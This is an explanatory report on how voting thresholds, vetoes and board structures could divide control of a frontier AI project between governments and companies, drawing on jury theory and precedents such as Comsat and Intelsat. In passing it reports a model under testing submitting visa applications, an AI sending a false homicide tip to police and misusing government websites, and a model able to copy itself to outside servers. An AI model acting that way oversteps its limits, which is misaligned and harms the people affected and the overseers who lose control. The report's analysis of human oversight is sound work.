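# Voting and veto rules for public-private bodies that control frontier AI

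## What a public-private body for frontier AI would decide

A frontier AI project is an organisation that trains and runs AI models at or near the most capable level. The best-known American ones belong to private companies, namely OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A hybrid body is a decision-making body on which public authorities and private parties both hold votes or vetoes. If a government and a company agreed to control a frontier AI project together, they would need a hybrid body, probably a board of officials, company representatives and some outside experts, with rules about who can outvote whom.

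No public-private body for frontier AI exists as of December 2026. There are some precedents in satellites, mortgage finance, uranium enrichment and fighter aircraft, where governments have shared control with companies and with each other.

The case for sharing control is that few people trust either a company or a government to control frontier AI alone. A company earns money by releasing a model but bears only part of the harm if the model is dangerous. A government can order a halt, but its officials usually know less about the model than its developers do and may want to use it for purposes that many citizens would reject.

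### The decisions

A public-private body in charge of a frontier AI project would face at least nine kinds of decision. The table sorts them by how quickly each must be made and whether the result can be undone. The times are rough estimates.

| Decision | Time available | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Halting a training run or a model in use | Minutes to hours | Yes, by restarting, though the lost time is gone |
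| Restarting after a halt | Days to weeks | Only by halting again; harm done in between remains |
| Letting staff use a new model | Days to weeks | Mostly, unless the model has already acted outside the company |
| Releasing a model to the public | Weeks | Partly; the company can withdraw access, but not what users have made or learned with it |
| Starting a training run | Weeks to months | Mostly; developers can stop the run and delete the model, but not recover the money |
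| Sharing model weights, the files that constitute the trained model | Weeks to months | No, once outsiders hold copies |
| Setting the values a model learns in training | Months | Partly, by retraining, if someone notices the fault |
| Setting the budget | Once a year | Partly; next year's budget can differ |
| Appointing the chief executive | Months, or days after a sudden departure | Yes, by dismissal, at some cost |

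A model can cause harm before its public release, and a body that voted only on releases would have no say over testing. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, citing a State Department spokesman, that a new White House task force on AI took its first action in October 2026 after a model that Anthropic was still testing had submitted visa applications.

Most decisions on the list are go decisions, which let a project train, release or restart a model. Stop decisions withhold, pause or halt one. A missed stop lets an unsafe action proceed, and a false stop blocks a safe one. Halting is unusual because it is both the most urgent decision and one of the easiest to reverse. A committee cannot assemble in minutes, so in practice somebody on duty must be able to halt a model without a vote. Sharing weights, by contrast, can nearly always wait, and a later vote cannot undo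 it.

People disagree about how much harm a mistaken halt does. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares five companies' policy statements, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, believes delaying a release "even by a month" could lose the United States its lead. Similar worries seem to have influenced policy already. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies for early access to their models. The order allowed 30 days for the voluntary review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). If Zuckerberg is right, a halt is reversible only in the sense that the machines can be restarted. Still, a company can count the weeks it lost to a mistaken halt and argue for a faster procedure next time, whereas no later decision can undo the copying of its weights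 by a hostile group.

### The vocabulary of voting

Suppose a hybrid body has nine members with one vote each: three government officials, three company representatives and three outside experts. Each group's voting share, meaning its fraction of all votes, is one third. That share may differ from ownership, since the government could own a tenth of the company, or none of it, and still hold three votes.

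The threshold is the number or share of votes a proposal needs to pass. If it is five, any two groups voting together can overrule the remaining one. If it is seven, any three members can stop a proposal, because the other six fall short. A group that can stop a proposal but is too small to pass one is called a blocking minority. With *n* votes in total and a threshold of *q*, the smallest blocking minority has *n* − *q* + 1 members. The quorum is the set of members who must take part for a vote to count. If it must include an official, the officials can prevent a vote by staying away.

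A veto is the power of one member or group to block a decision that the others support. Founders of joint bodies often limit vetoes to reserved matters, which are listed decisions that need either a larger majority than usual or the consent of a named party. A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over listed decisions regardless of how much of the company it owns. The American government holds a golden share in US Steel, while its stake in Intel is passive. In AI, discussion has so far focused on ownership. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 5% government stake in his company.

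A default rule determines the outcome if the body reaches no decision. For example, a halted model might stay halted. An indemnity is a promise by one party, often the state, to pay another party's liabilities.

### How shared control goes wrong

Four problems recur when parties with different interests share a vote.

A body is deadlocked when no option can get the votes it needs, and the outcome then depends on the default rule. In a nine-member body with a threshold of seven, any three members can block a decision. They can put a suspect model back into service if a halt lapses unless seven members confirm it, or keep a safe model switched off indefinitely if a halt lasts until seven members vote to restart.

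Capture means one interest steers a body that was meant to balance or oversee it. People usually fear capture by industry. In September 2026, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The charge deserves some caution because Gomez competes with those companies, but rivals are also well placed to notice when a safety rule would mainly keep them out.

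A government can capture a body as well. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, writes in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026. He is arguing against a new AI regulator, but the point also applies to a public-private body. Three officials from different agencies may in effect cast a single vote if the President can dismiss all of them.

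Vetoes are easy to misuse because the holder rarely has to show that they are using the veto for its intended purpose. An official with a safety veto over releases could hold up a harmless model until the company agreed to an unrelated government contract. A company with a veto over the budget could block funding for the safety team. Requiring written reasons helps a little, but safety evidence is often ambiguous enough for a veto holder to use it as a pretext.

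Joint decisions also make responsibility unclear. When a company alone releases a model that causes harm, courts and the public know whom to pursue. After a joint vote, the company can say that officials approved the release, officials can say that they relied on the company's tests, and the experts can say that they only advised. An indemnity may make this worse, since the party that made the mistake no longer pays for it, but without one, cautious members may refuse to approve anything.

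### The position in December 2026

The American government's current policy is to have the companies police themselves. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI; Trump ordered the change in official usage the same day.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding". The signatories accepted "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and the text leaves room for future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, took it as evidence that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

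The accord had no deadlines until the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the published commitments gives an official a vote on anything a company does.

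The Super Intelligence Force, which agreed those dates with the companies, is a government task force that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends in mid-February 2027. The Force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers, with one part on "model control and accountability". Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary and one of the Force's vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

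The Force's tone has been harder than the accord's. After Anthropic disclosed that its AI had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police and interacted improperly with government websites, the Force told companies to report security incidents and remedy the harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," it warned. VandeHei and Allen contrasted this with the voluntary system Trump had endorsed weeks before. It is unclear what power the Force has to enforce the warning. Its first official meeting, held the same week, did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan. Gadinis writes that since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. But even with an enforceable duty to report, the government would learn of a company's decision only after the company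 had made it.

In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, to test the most powerful AI systems before release. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), relaying reporting by The Information in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Nobody has yet set out its enforcement powers.

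The comparison with FINRA is imperfect because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, while the current plan has no federal oversight. The three companies had wanted such oversight, but that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. They hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No report of a launch had appeared by the first week of December.

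### Setting standards and controlling a project

A standards body writes rules in advance for a whole class of cases, and someone then checks whether companies follow them. A body that controls a project makes individual decisions, such as whether to release a particular model this week. The planned Standards Authority would shape how companies test a model before release, but it would not choose a chief executive, set a budget, or decide when a halted model may restart.

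Pielemeier and colleagues show how much the companies differ on what power government should have over a release. Google proposes an industry-funded, government-supervised organisation. Developers would certify their own compliance to it before releasing a significantly more capable model, and the government would have no discretionary power to block the release. OpenAI wants the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation to become the government's main testing body, but does not address whether the center could stop a release. Anthropic would give a new agency the explicit power to block a model that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. In a 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed licences for deploying models and for the data centres that train them. Meta rejects review before release and offers instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training.

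Even the Anthropic and Microsoft proposals fall well short of joint control. An outside agency that can refuse a release or a licence can veto one or two of the nine decisions, but it cannot move money from a new product to safety research. Some of the schemes in congressional bills and model treaties come closer to a shared vote.

Gadinis thinks written standards and independent auditors would work better than a regulator, citing accounting as an example. Professional accounting bodies founded an international standards committee in 1973. In 2001 reformers separated its standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it, and in 2009 a group of securities regulators gained a veto only over who sits on the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. This arrangement is a precedent for keeping a public veto narrow, and it offers some protection against capture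 by either industry or government.

Standard-setting is less helpful for decisions about a particular model. Auditors can establish that a company followed its procedure, which is where Google's proposed annual audits would begin, without establishing that it was right to release the model. With yearly audits, they may also discover months too late that the company should have halted a model. Standards do keep responsibility clear, because the company still makes the decision and answers for it.

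The closest thing to a shared decision so far was made without a voting rule. According to Gadinis, Anthropic concluded in April 2026 that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and limited it to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. It widened access in July, after the federal government signed off. But the June executive order creates no licensing, permitting or approval requirement for new models, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, so it did not specify what Anthropic should do if officials refused or failed to reply.

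## How voting rules divide power and produce errors

A member's voting share is a poor guide to its power, because power depends on how often the member's votes change a result. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, proposed a way to measure this in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965). A coalition is any set of members who might vote for a proposal together, and a member is critical to a coalition if it wins with that member and loses without it. A member's Banzhaf index is the number of coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

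Suppose a government has 40 votes in a hybrid body, a company has 35 and outside investors have 25. If a proposal needs 51 votes, any two of them can pass it. Each member is critical to two coalitions, one with each of the other members. When all three vote yes, no member is critical, because any two would have been enough. Each member therefore has a third of the power, although the government has 15 more votes than the investors.

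At a threshold of 66 votes, the government and the investors together fall one vote short. A proposal passes if and only if the government and the company both support it, so each has a veto, and the investors' 25 votes never affect the outcome.

| Threshold | Who can pass a proposal | Government (40 votes) | Company (35 votes) | Investors (25 votes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 60 | Any two members | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
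| 61 to 65 | The government with either of the others | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 66 to 75 | The government with the company | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 76 to 100 | Only all three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Investors negotiating these terms should probably care more about the threshold than about a few extra votes. Raising the threshold from 65 to 66 takes away all their power, and raising it from 75 to 76 gives them a veto.

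Luxembourg, a founding member of the European Economic Community, had a vote on the community's council but no power in weighted votes on Commission proposals. From 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 of the 17 to pass. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other countries' yes votes came to exactly 11, which was impossible because each of them had an even number of votes. A large member can also have more power than its share of the votes suggests. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) needs 85% of the votes to amend its rules, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough research note that draws partly on conversations with language models. The United States has about 17%, so it is the only country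 that can block an amendment by itself. A member with 52% of the votes, the share that one proposal would give the United States in an international AI project, decides every simple-majority vote by itself, so its partners have no power in those votes.

The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, but officials who answer to the same President will often vote alike. In the nine-member body of officials, company representatives and experts, with a threshold of five, the officials together have a third of the power if all nine members vote independently. Their share rises to 45% if they always vote as one while the other six vote independently. It returns to a third if the company representatives and the experts each form a bloc too.

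The index can also give the same score to different kinds of power. In the table, each member scores one third at thresholds of both 51 and 76. At 51, four of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes pass a proposal, whereas only one does at 76. A member's power at the higher threshold is therefore almost entirely the power to block.

### The threshold for a halt

Members of a safety committee may want the same outcome and still disagree because the evidence about a model is unclear. The voting threshold then determines which mistakes the committee makes.

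Suppose seven members vote on whether to halt a model. Each votes "stop" with probability 0.7 if the model is unsafe and 0.2 if it is safe, independently of the others, and one model in ten is unsafe. These figures are only illustrative. Let *k* be the number of stop votes needed for a halt. The probability of a missed stop, M(*k*), is the chance that an unsafe model gets fewer than *k* stop votes. The probability of a false stop, F(*k*), is the chance that a safe one gets at least *k*:

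M(*k*) = the sum, for *i* from 0 to *k* − 1, of C(7, *i*) × 0.7ⁱ × 0.3⁷⁻ⁱ

F(*k*) = the sum, for *i* from *k* to 7, of C(7, *i*) × 0.2ⁱ × 0.8⁷⁻ⁱ

C(7, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* members out of seven. If a missed stop costs *R* times as much as a false one, the expected loss per decision, counted in false stops, is:

L(*k*) = 0.1 × *R* × M(*k*) + 0.9 × F(*k*)

| Stop votes needed | Missed stops | False stops | Loss if *R* = 10 | Loss if *R* = 100 | Loss if *R* = 1,000 |
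|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 79% | 0.711 | 0.713 | **0.733** |
| 2 | 0.4% | 42% | 0.385 | **0.419** | 0.760 |
| 3 | 2.9% | 15% | 0.162 | 0.421 | 3.013 |
| 4 | 12.6% | 3.3% | **0.156** | 1.290 | 12.634 |

If a missed stop does 10 times as much harm as a false one, an ordinary majority of four votes is best. At 100 times, two votes are best, though only slightly better than three. At 1,000 times, a single member should be able to halt the model, and majority rule would lead to about 17 times as much expected harm as that rule. Thresholds above four are worse in all three cases.

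The best threshold falls slowly because each stop vote is strong evidence that the model is unsafe. Changing one member's vote from "go" to "stop" multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by about nine. If exactly two of the seven members vote to stop, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1%, compared with 9% for three votes and 47% for four. A 1% chance of disaster justifies a halt only if the disaster is about 100 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, so thresholds of two and three votes perform almost equally well at that ratio.

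These results depend on the cost ratio and the share of models that are unsafe, and nobody knows either number well. Someone who shares Zuckerberg's fear of delay will choose a lower ratio and want a higher stop threshold. If one model in a hundred were unsafe instead of one in ten, a threshold of four votes would be best even at a ratio of 100. With one model in ten unsafe and a ratio above about 8,600, the committee should halt every model even if nobody votes to stop it. Anyone who thinks the ratio is that high should probably oppose running the project at all.

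The harm from a false stop also depends on how the body handles restarts. Under the one-vote rule, the committee would halt about four out of five safe models. That might be tolerable if a second review took two days, but probably not if it took three months. A quick and reliable restart procedure makes false stops less harmful, which justifies requiring fewer votes to halt a model.

### Members who read the same report

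The calculation assumes that members make their mistakes independently, but in practice they often won't. All seven may rely on one evaluation report, probably written by the company's own staff. If the evaluators failed to notice that a model could copy itself to outside servers, the members are likely to overlook it too. In the extreme case, where every member follows the report and the report is as reliable as one member was in the example, the committee misses 30% of unsafe models and halts 20% of safe ones, whatever the threshold.

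A board misses many more unsafe models if its members all follow the report even occasionally. If they follow it in one decision out of ten and judge independently in the other nine, missed stops rise nearly 140-fold, from 0.02% to about 3%, when one vote is enough for a halt. If they follow it half the time, at least 15% of unsafe models get through at any threshold. In that case, the lowest expected loss for a cost ratio of 100 rises from 0.42 to 1.80.

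Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the threshold makes no difference when everybody votes the same way. It would help more to pay a second group of evaluators to test the model with different methods, let the outside experts run their own tests, or ask members to write down a provisional vote before they meet. Adding two more officials who read the same report would achieve very little.

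### Strategic voting

Requiring every member's consent to release a model could be a mistake, even for people who fear missed stops more than delays. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) showed why, using a mathematical model of juries. Such people might prefer unanimity because it seems to be the most cautious rule. It is the same as the one-vote stop rule, since a single objection keeps the model off the market.

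In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jury model, all jurors want to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, but each has seen different evidence. Under unanimity, one juror's vote changes the verdict only if every other juror votes to convict. A juror who realizes this will decide as if the others had all voted to convict. In that case, their combined evidence probably outweighs the juror's own doubts, so the juror votes to convict too. When every juror reasons this way, the votes no longer reflect what each of them saw. In this model, unanimity can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and a larger jury may convict the innocent more often.

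The same thing happens in the seven-member example. Suppose a missed stop is 100 times as bad as a false one, and a release needs all seven members to vote "go". One member has seen something worrying. Their vote matters only if the other six vote to release. In that case, if the six voted honestly, the chance that the model is unsafe is about 0.1%, even counting the worried member's own evidence. That is too low to justify a halt at this ratio, so the worried member should vote to release.

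If everyone always did this, the votes would carry no information, and a worried member would do better to object. In the symmetric equilibrium, where all members use the same strategy and none can do better by changing it, members with worrying evidence vote "stop" about 77% of the time. The committee then misses 0.43% of unsafe models and halts 69% of safe ones. If two stop votes were required and members voted honestly, it would miss 0.38% of unsafe models and halt 42% of safe ones. Unanimity therefore produces more of both errors, even though it was supposed to reduce the share of unsafe models missed.

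*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves a more general result for groups whose members share the same goals but differ in ability. Voting honestly is rational for all of them only if the threshold is the best one available. At a cost ratio of 100, the best threshold in the example is two, and with that threshold members do have reason to vote honestly. If the founders choose a stricter rule to be safe, members may compensate for it in how they vote.

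*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory. Groups of three or six people voted on which of two jars the experimenters were using, one representing guilt and the other innocence. Before voting, each person privately drew a ball that pointed to the right jar 70% of the time. When conviction requires a unanimous vote, the theory predicts that people whose ball suggested innocence will still vote to convict 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% of the time in groups of six. Participants did so a little more than a third of the time in groups of three and just under half the time in groups of six.

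So people do vote strategically, but the groups' verdicts fitted the theory less well. It predicted that wrongful convictions under unanimity would become more common as groups grew, but they became rarer. In groups of six, unanimity also led to fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule. This is probably because some people vote on their own evidence even when the theory predicts they will vote strategically, and under unanimity one of them can prevent a conviction.

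Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* disputes the assumptions of Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model. Real jurors talk before they vote, and a divided jury usually leads to a mistrial and perhaps a new trial. The model leaves out discussion and treats anything short of a unanimous conviction as an acquittal. When Coughlan adds discussion and mistrials, jurors can have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity looks much better. A hybrid body could copy both conditions, for instance by holding a non-binding poll first and sending a disputed AI model for more tests before a second vote.

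Discussion helps less if members want different things. A company representative may put the cost ratio at 10 and an official at 1,000. If the company representative knows that any sign of doubt will lead the official to halt the model, they have a reason to keep quiet about a troubling test result. This seems a bigger danger for a hybrid body than the subtle reasoning in the jury model, because the company usually has the best evidence. Members also worry about blame, so someone with doubts may vote "stop" to have the objection on record. That would offset some of the strategic voting that Feddersen and Pesendorfer describe.

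### The cost of deciding and the cost of losing

When members have different interests, founders must also decide how much protection to give the losing side. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagine a person choosing a voting rule without knowing which side they will be on in later votes. Any rule exposes that person to two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's decisions may do to them. These fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero at unanimity because the person can block anything harmful. Decision-making costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. These rise with the threshold, most steeply near unanimity, where each remaining holdout can demand large concessions. The best threshold is the one that minimises the sum of the two costs.

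In the chapter on *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. In a frontier AI project, the time available for bargaining varies widely between decisions. Members can bargain at length over sharing model weights but not over an emergency halt. The argument therefore supports a high voting threshold for sharing weights and a very low one for an emergency halt.

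Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, apply much the same reasoning to governments, weighing the costs of reaching a decision against the costs of exploitation. In the earlier example of a body with 40, 35 and 25 votes, if an extra month of testing is worth $300 million to the government and $50 million to the company but costs the investors $100 million, the net gain is $250 million. With a threshold of 51, the government and the company can go ahead. Under unanimity, they must compensate the investors, who may hold out for much more than $100 million. But if the government and the company want to take $200 million of the investors' profits for a project worth only $50 million to each of them, the project wastes $100 million. It would still pass with a threshold of 51, whereas unanimity would let the investors block it.

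Posner and Sykes expect groups whose members are alike to accept lower voting thresholds, since a member is less likely to suffer from a majority that shares its aims. A government and a profit-making company are not very alike, so they would probably insist on stricter rules than a group of similar companies and reach deadlock more often as a result.

Members can sometimes escape a strict rule by leaving. Forethought cites a case from Posner and Sykes in which some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) resisted new commitments in the 1990s. The largest trading powers got around them by withdrawing and signing a new treaty, which created the World Trade Organization (WTO). The others had to join it or lose the benefits of trading with those powers under the old agreement. The ability to leave also protects weak members. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied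 international organisations created between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they needed unanimity. An exit clause would suit investors in an AI project, who could sell their shares. Granting one to the company would be much harder if leaving meant taking the model weights with it.

Posner and Sykes consider every existing voting system unsatisfactory, and blame this more on the intellectual difficulty of the problem than on the selfishness of powerful countries. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes with credits and the cost is the square of the number bought, so two votes cost four credits and three cost nine. Members would spend more on the decisions they care about most. Posner and Sykes concede that the idea may be too new to adopt soon. It also seems badly suited to safety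 decisions, because a member who had spent heavily in a budget dispute could run out of credits before an urgent vote on a halt.

### What governments have chosen

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. According to Forethought's summary, about 45% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted votes. Small organisations and those concerned with security were more likely to use unanimity. The figures describe the ordinary rule of each organisation's highest body at its founding, so they leave out special majorities for particular decisions.

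Later practice has moved towards consensus, under which a decision passes if no member formally objects. Gould (2016), in *What Consensus?*, coded the rules of 219 international organisations and found that more than 40% used consensus by 2012, after an abrupt rise since 1990. This has not clearly made them work better. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022) surveyed about 1,000 delegates to some 50 organisations, and those whose organisations decided by consensus rated them worse at solving problems than other delegates rated theirs. These ratings were the delegates' impressions, and organisations may choose consensus because their problems are harder to begin with.

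Formal votes still matter when a body decides by consensus. Blake and Payton point out that members negotiate with a possible vote in mind, and often give way when they know they would lose. Where everyone has a veto, any member can use it as leverage. In March 2011, Turkey wanted NATO to take political control of the military campaign in Libya, but France wanted to leave control with a smaller coalition, so Turkey blocked NATO's planning.

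Sometimes an essential member will join only if it gets a veto. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association, an organisation of countries producing aluminium ore, and the others accepted a unanimity rule to secure its membership. A leading AI company might be in a similar position, since a government can't easily replace the company's models and staff. The comparison is limited, because nearly all the organisations in these studies consist only of governments. An exception in Forethought's note is Gavi, a public-private partnership that funds vaccines in poorer countries. Its board seeks consensus and votes if that fails, and governments hold far more seats than vaccine makers.

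Most organisations use different thresholds for different decisions, and they tend to reserve the strictest for money, security and changes to the rules themselves. The IMF needs 70% for some financial decisions and 85% for amendments. Intelsat, which ran a global satellite network, lowered its threshold if certain decisions stalled. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, requires its council to be unanimous on sharing out revenue but sets a lower threshold for other matters of substance. Posner and Sykes see some logic in strict rules when members are only dividing money, because the danger that a majority will exploit the minority is high and delay does relatively little harm. By that logic, an AI project could require near-unanimity to distribute profits without applying the same rule to safety tests.

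The Seabed Authority's council also uses separate chambers. Its members belong to four groups, including large consumers of minerals, investors in mining and developing countries, and most substantive decisions need two thirds of the whole council and the support of each group. The equivalent in the nine-member hybrid body would be to require a majority of each group, or two of its three members. This avoids any argument over weights, but it lets any two members of the same group block a proposal, whereas blocking takes three members under an overall threshold of seven.

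The WTO uses a rule called reverse consensus for trade disputes. A panel's final ruling takes effect unless all members, including the country that won, agree to reject it. If a hybrid body applied the same rule to a halt, one member who still thought the model unsafe could keep it switched off.

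## Comsat and Intelsat: weighted votes and a falling threshold

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that lowered its voting threshold when certain decisions stalled, mixed public and private control at two levels. Most of its members were governments or their post offices, but a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), cast the American vote. Telephone companies, ordinary shareholders and the President each chose some of Comsat's directors.

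### Comsat's board

American officials disagreed about who should own communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the Defense Department preferred private ownership because it expected public ownership to take longer to set up. The State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with foreign governments itself. The Justice Department also wanted public ownership, because it feared a monopoly.

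Congress compromised in the Communications Satellite Act of 1962. *Creation of a Communications Satellite Corporation*, an excerpt from the Act on the website of Japan's space agency, JAXA, sets out the terms. Comsat was to be a for-profit company, not a government agency. Communications carriers (telephone and telegraph companies) elected six of its 15 directors each year. The other shareholders elected six more, and the President appointed three with the Senate's consent. The carriers together could own at most half the shares. No carrier could vote for more than three candidates, so AT&T, by far the largest, could not fill all six carrier seats.

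If each group had voted as a bloc and decisions had needed eight votes, a simple majority, any two groups could have outvoted the third, so the President's directors would have had a third of the voting power with a fifth of the seats.

### Competitors as directors

The carriers used and partly owned the undersea telephone cables that competed with satellites. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Comsat's corporate secretary recalled that the carrier directors represented "the primary competitors, the primary customers and the primary owners." Comsat could hardly do without the carriers, because it began with no customers of its own. It got its first business when AT&T agreed to split overseas traffic equally between satellites and cables.

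Ted Westfall, a Comsat director from the telecommunications group ITT, was certain he had a conflict of interest. The worst disagreement was over Comsat's wish to sell circuits directly to users, when the carriers wanted it to sell only to them. Whenever the board approached this subject, the carrier directors left the room, Westfall said in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Ted Westfall* (1985).

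The carriers could still put pressure on Comsat outside the boardroom. Soon after the first satellite entered service in 1965, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decided that Comsat could deal directly with television networks, but Comsat gave up the right. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Richard Colino* (1985), Colino, who had moved from the FCC to Comsat, blamed pressure from AT&T. He was in Paris at the time and heard only one end of the telephone calls.

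Leaving the room also made a board seat less valuable. Westfall concluded that ITT had no say in the policies it cared about, and that he could talk to Comsat's managers just as easily from outside the board. The Act gave carriers another reason to sell, because they could not count Comsat shares in their rate base, the investment on which regulators allowed them to earn a return.

ITT sold most of its COMSAT shares in 1967 and 1968 for about three times what it had paid, and both its directors resigned. COMSAT's *Report to the President and the Congress for the Calendar Year 1968* (1969) shows that the carriers' combined holding had fallen from 50% to 38%. In February 1969 Congress made the elected seats roughly proportional to shareholdings. At the next election the carriers were to have four directors and the other shareholders eight.

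A hybrid body for frontier AI would have the same difficulty if one of its company members competed with the project or sold it computing power. The body could easily bar that company from voting on its own contracts, but private pressure would be much harder to prevent, especially if the project had no other supplier.

### The President's directors

The three presidential directors served three-year terms, while the other directors were elected every year. Every director had one vote. The Act gave the presidential directors no veto, no reserved matters and no duty to report to the President. They could have decided the outcome when the carriers and the other shareholders disagreed, but there is little sign that they did.

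Westfall remembered the whole board as passive, and thought he was the only director to cast a dissenting vote in his time there. He could not recall the union leader George Meany, one of the President's appointees, ever commenting at a meeting. He thought the presidential directors did their job as they saw it, but knew too little about communications to question the managers. Westfall had fought Comsat for years, so he was not a neutral witness. Breslow thought the board was more involved than most, partly because it had to approve any spending above $100,000 until the late 1970s. But he too said the board worked by consensus and very rarely recorded a dissent.

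The government had much more influence from outside. The FCC regulated Comsat, federal officials approved its early borrowing, and the State Department led its negotiations with other countries. Even so, Comsat nearly refused to endorse the Intelsat agreements in June 1964. Shareholders had not yet elected any directors, so most board members were people the President had appointed to set up the company, and some of them wanted to wait for the elections. Colino, who was not at the meeting, had heard that the government flew members in on National Guard planes to make up a quorum, and that Comsat's chairman got the agreements approved by threatening that he and the company's president would resign.

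The reform of 1969 weakened the presidential directors without removing any of them. The ordinary shareholders' directors now held eight of the 15 seats, enough for a simple majority. If each group voted as a bloc, the President's three directors went from a third of the voting power to none. Founders who give the government a fixed number of seats should check what happens to its power when the remaining seats are reallocated among the other groups. Congress also gave the President seats on the boards of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

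### How Europe's block expired

Intelsat began in August 1964 with an interim agreement between governments. Each government could either invest and vote directly or name a public or private communications body to do so. West Germany named its post office, Japan named a company, and the United States named Comsat. National law determined how much control a government had over the body it named.

Each member's share of the votes equalled its share of the investment, which the negotiators had based on forecasts of telephone traffic. Comsat had 61 of the 100 votes, according to the annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), though Forethought gives the figure as 60.1%. The European members had 30.5 votes between them, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany.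 Canada (3.75), Australia (2.75) and Japan (2) had the other 8.5.

Weighted voting also suited Western Europe, which had more votes than most of the world. Britain took the IMF as its model (Slotten 2015, *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System*).

Article V required the governing committee to try for unanimity. If that failed, most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so Comsat could pass them alone. A higher threshold applied to fourteen reserved matters, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, prices and Comsat's fee as manager. To pass one of these, the members in favour needed a combined vote at least 12.5 votes larger than that of the largest member. An abstention therefore had the same effect as a vote against.

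The threshold was the American share plus 12.5 votes, or 73.5 votes at the start. The other members had only 39 votes, so Comsat had a veto. But Comsat needed 12.5 of those 39 votes, so members with more than 26.5 could block it. The Europeans had 30.5. If they all refused, Comsat could get at most 8.5 votes from Canada, Australia and Japan, which was four too few.

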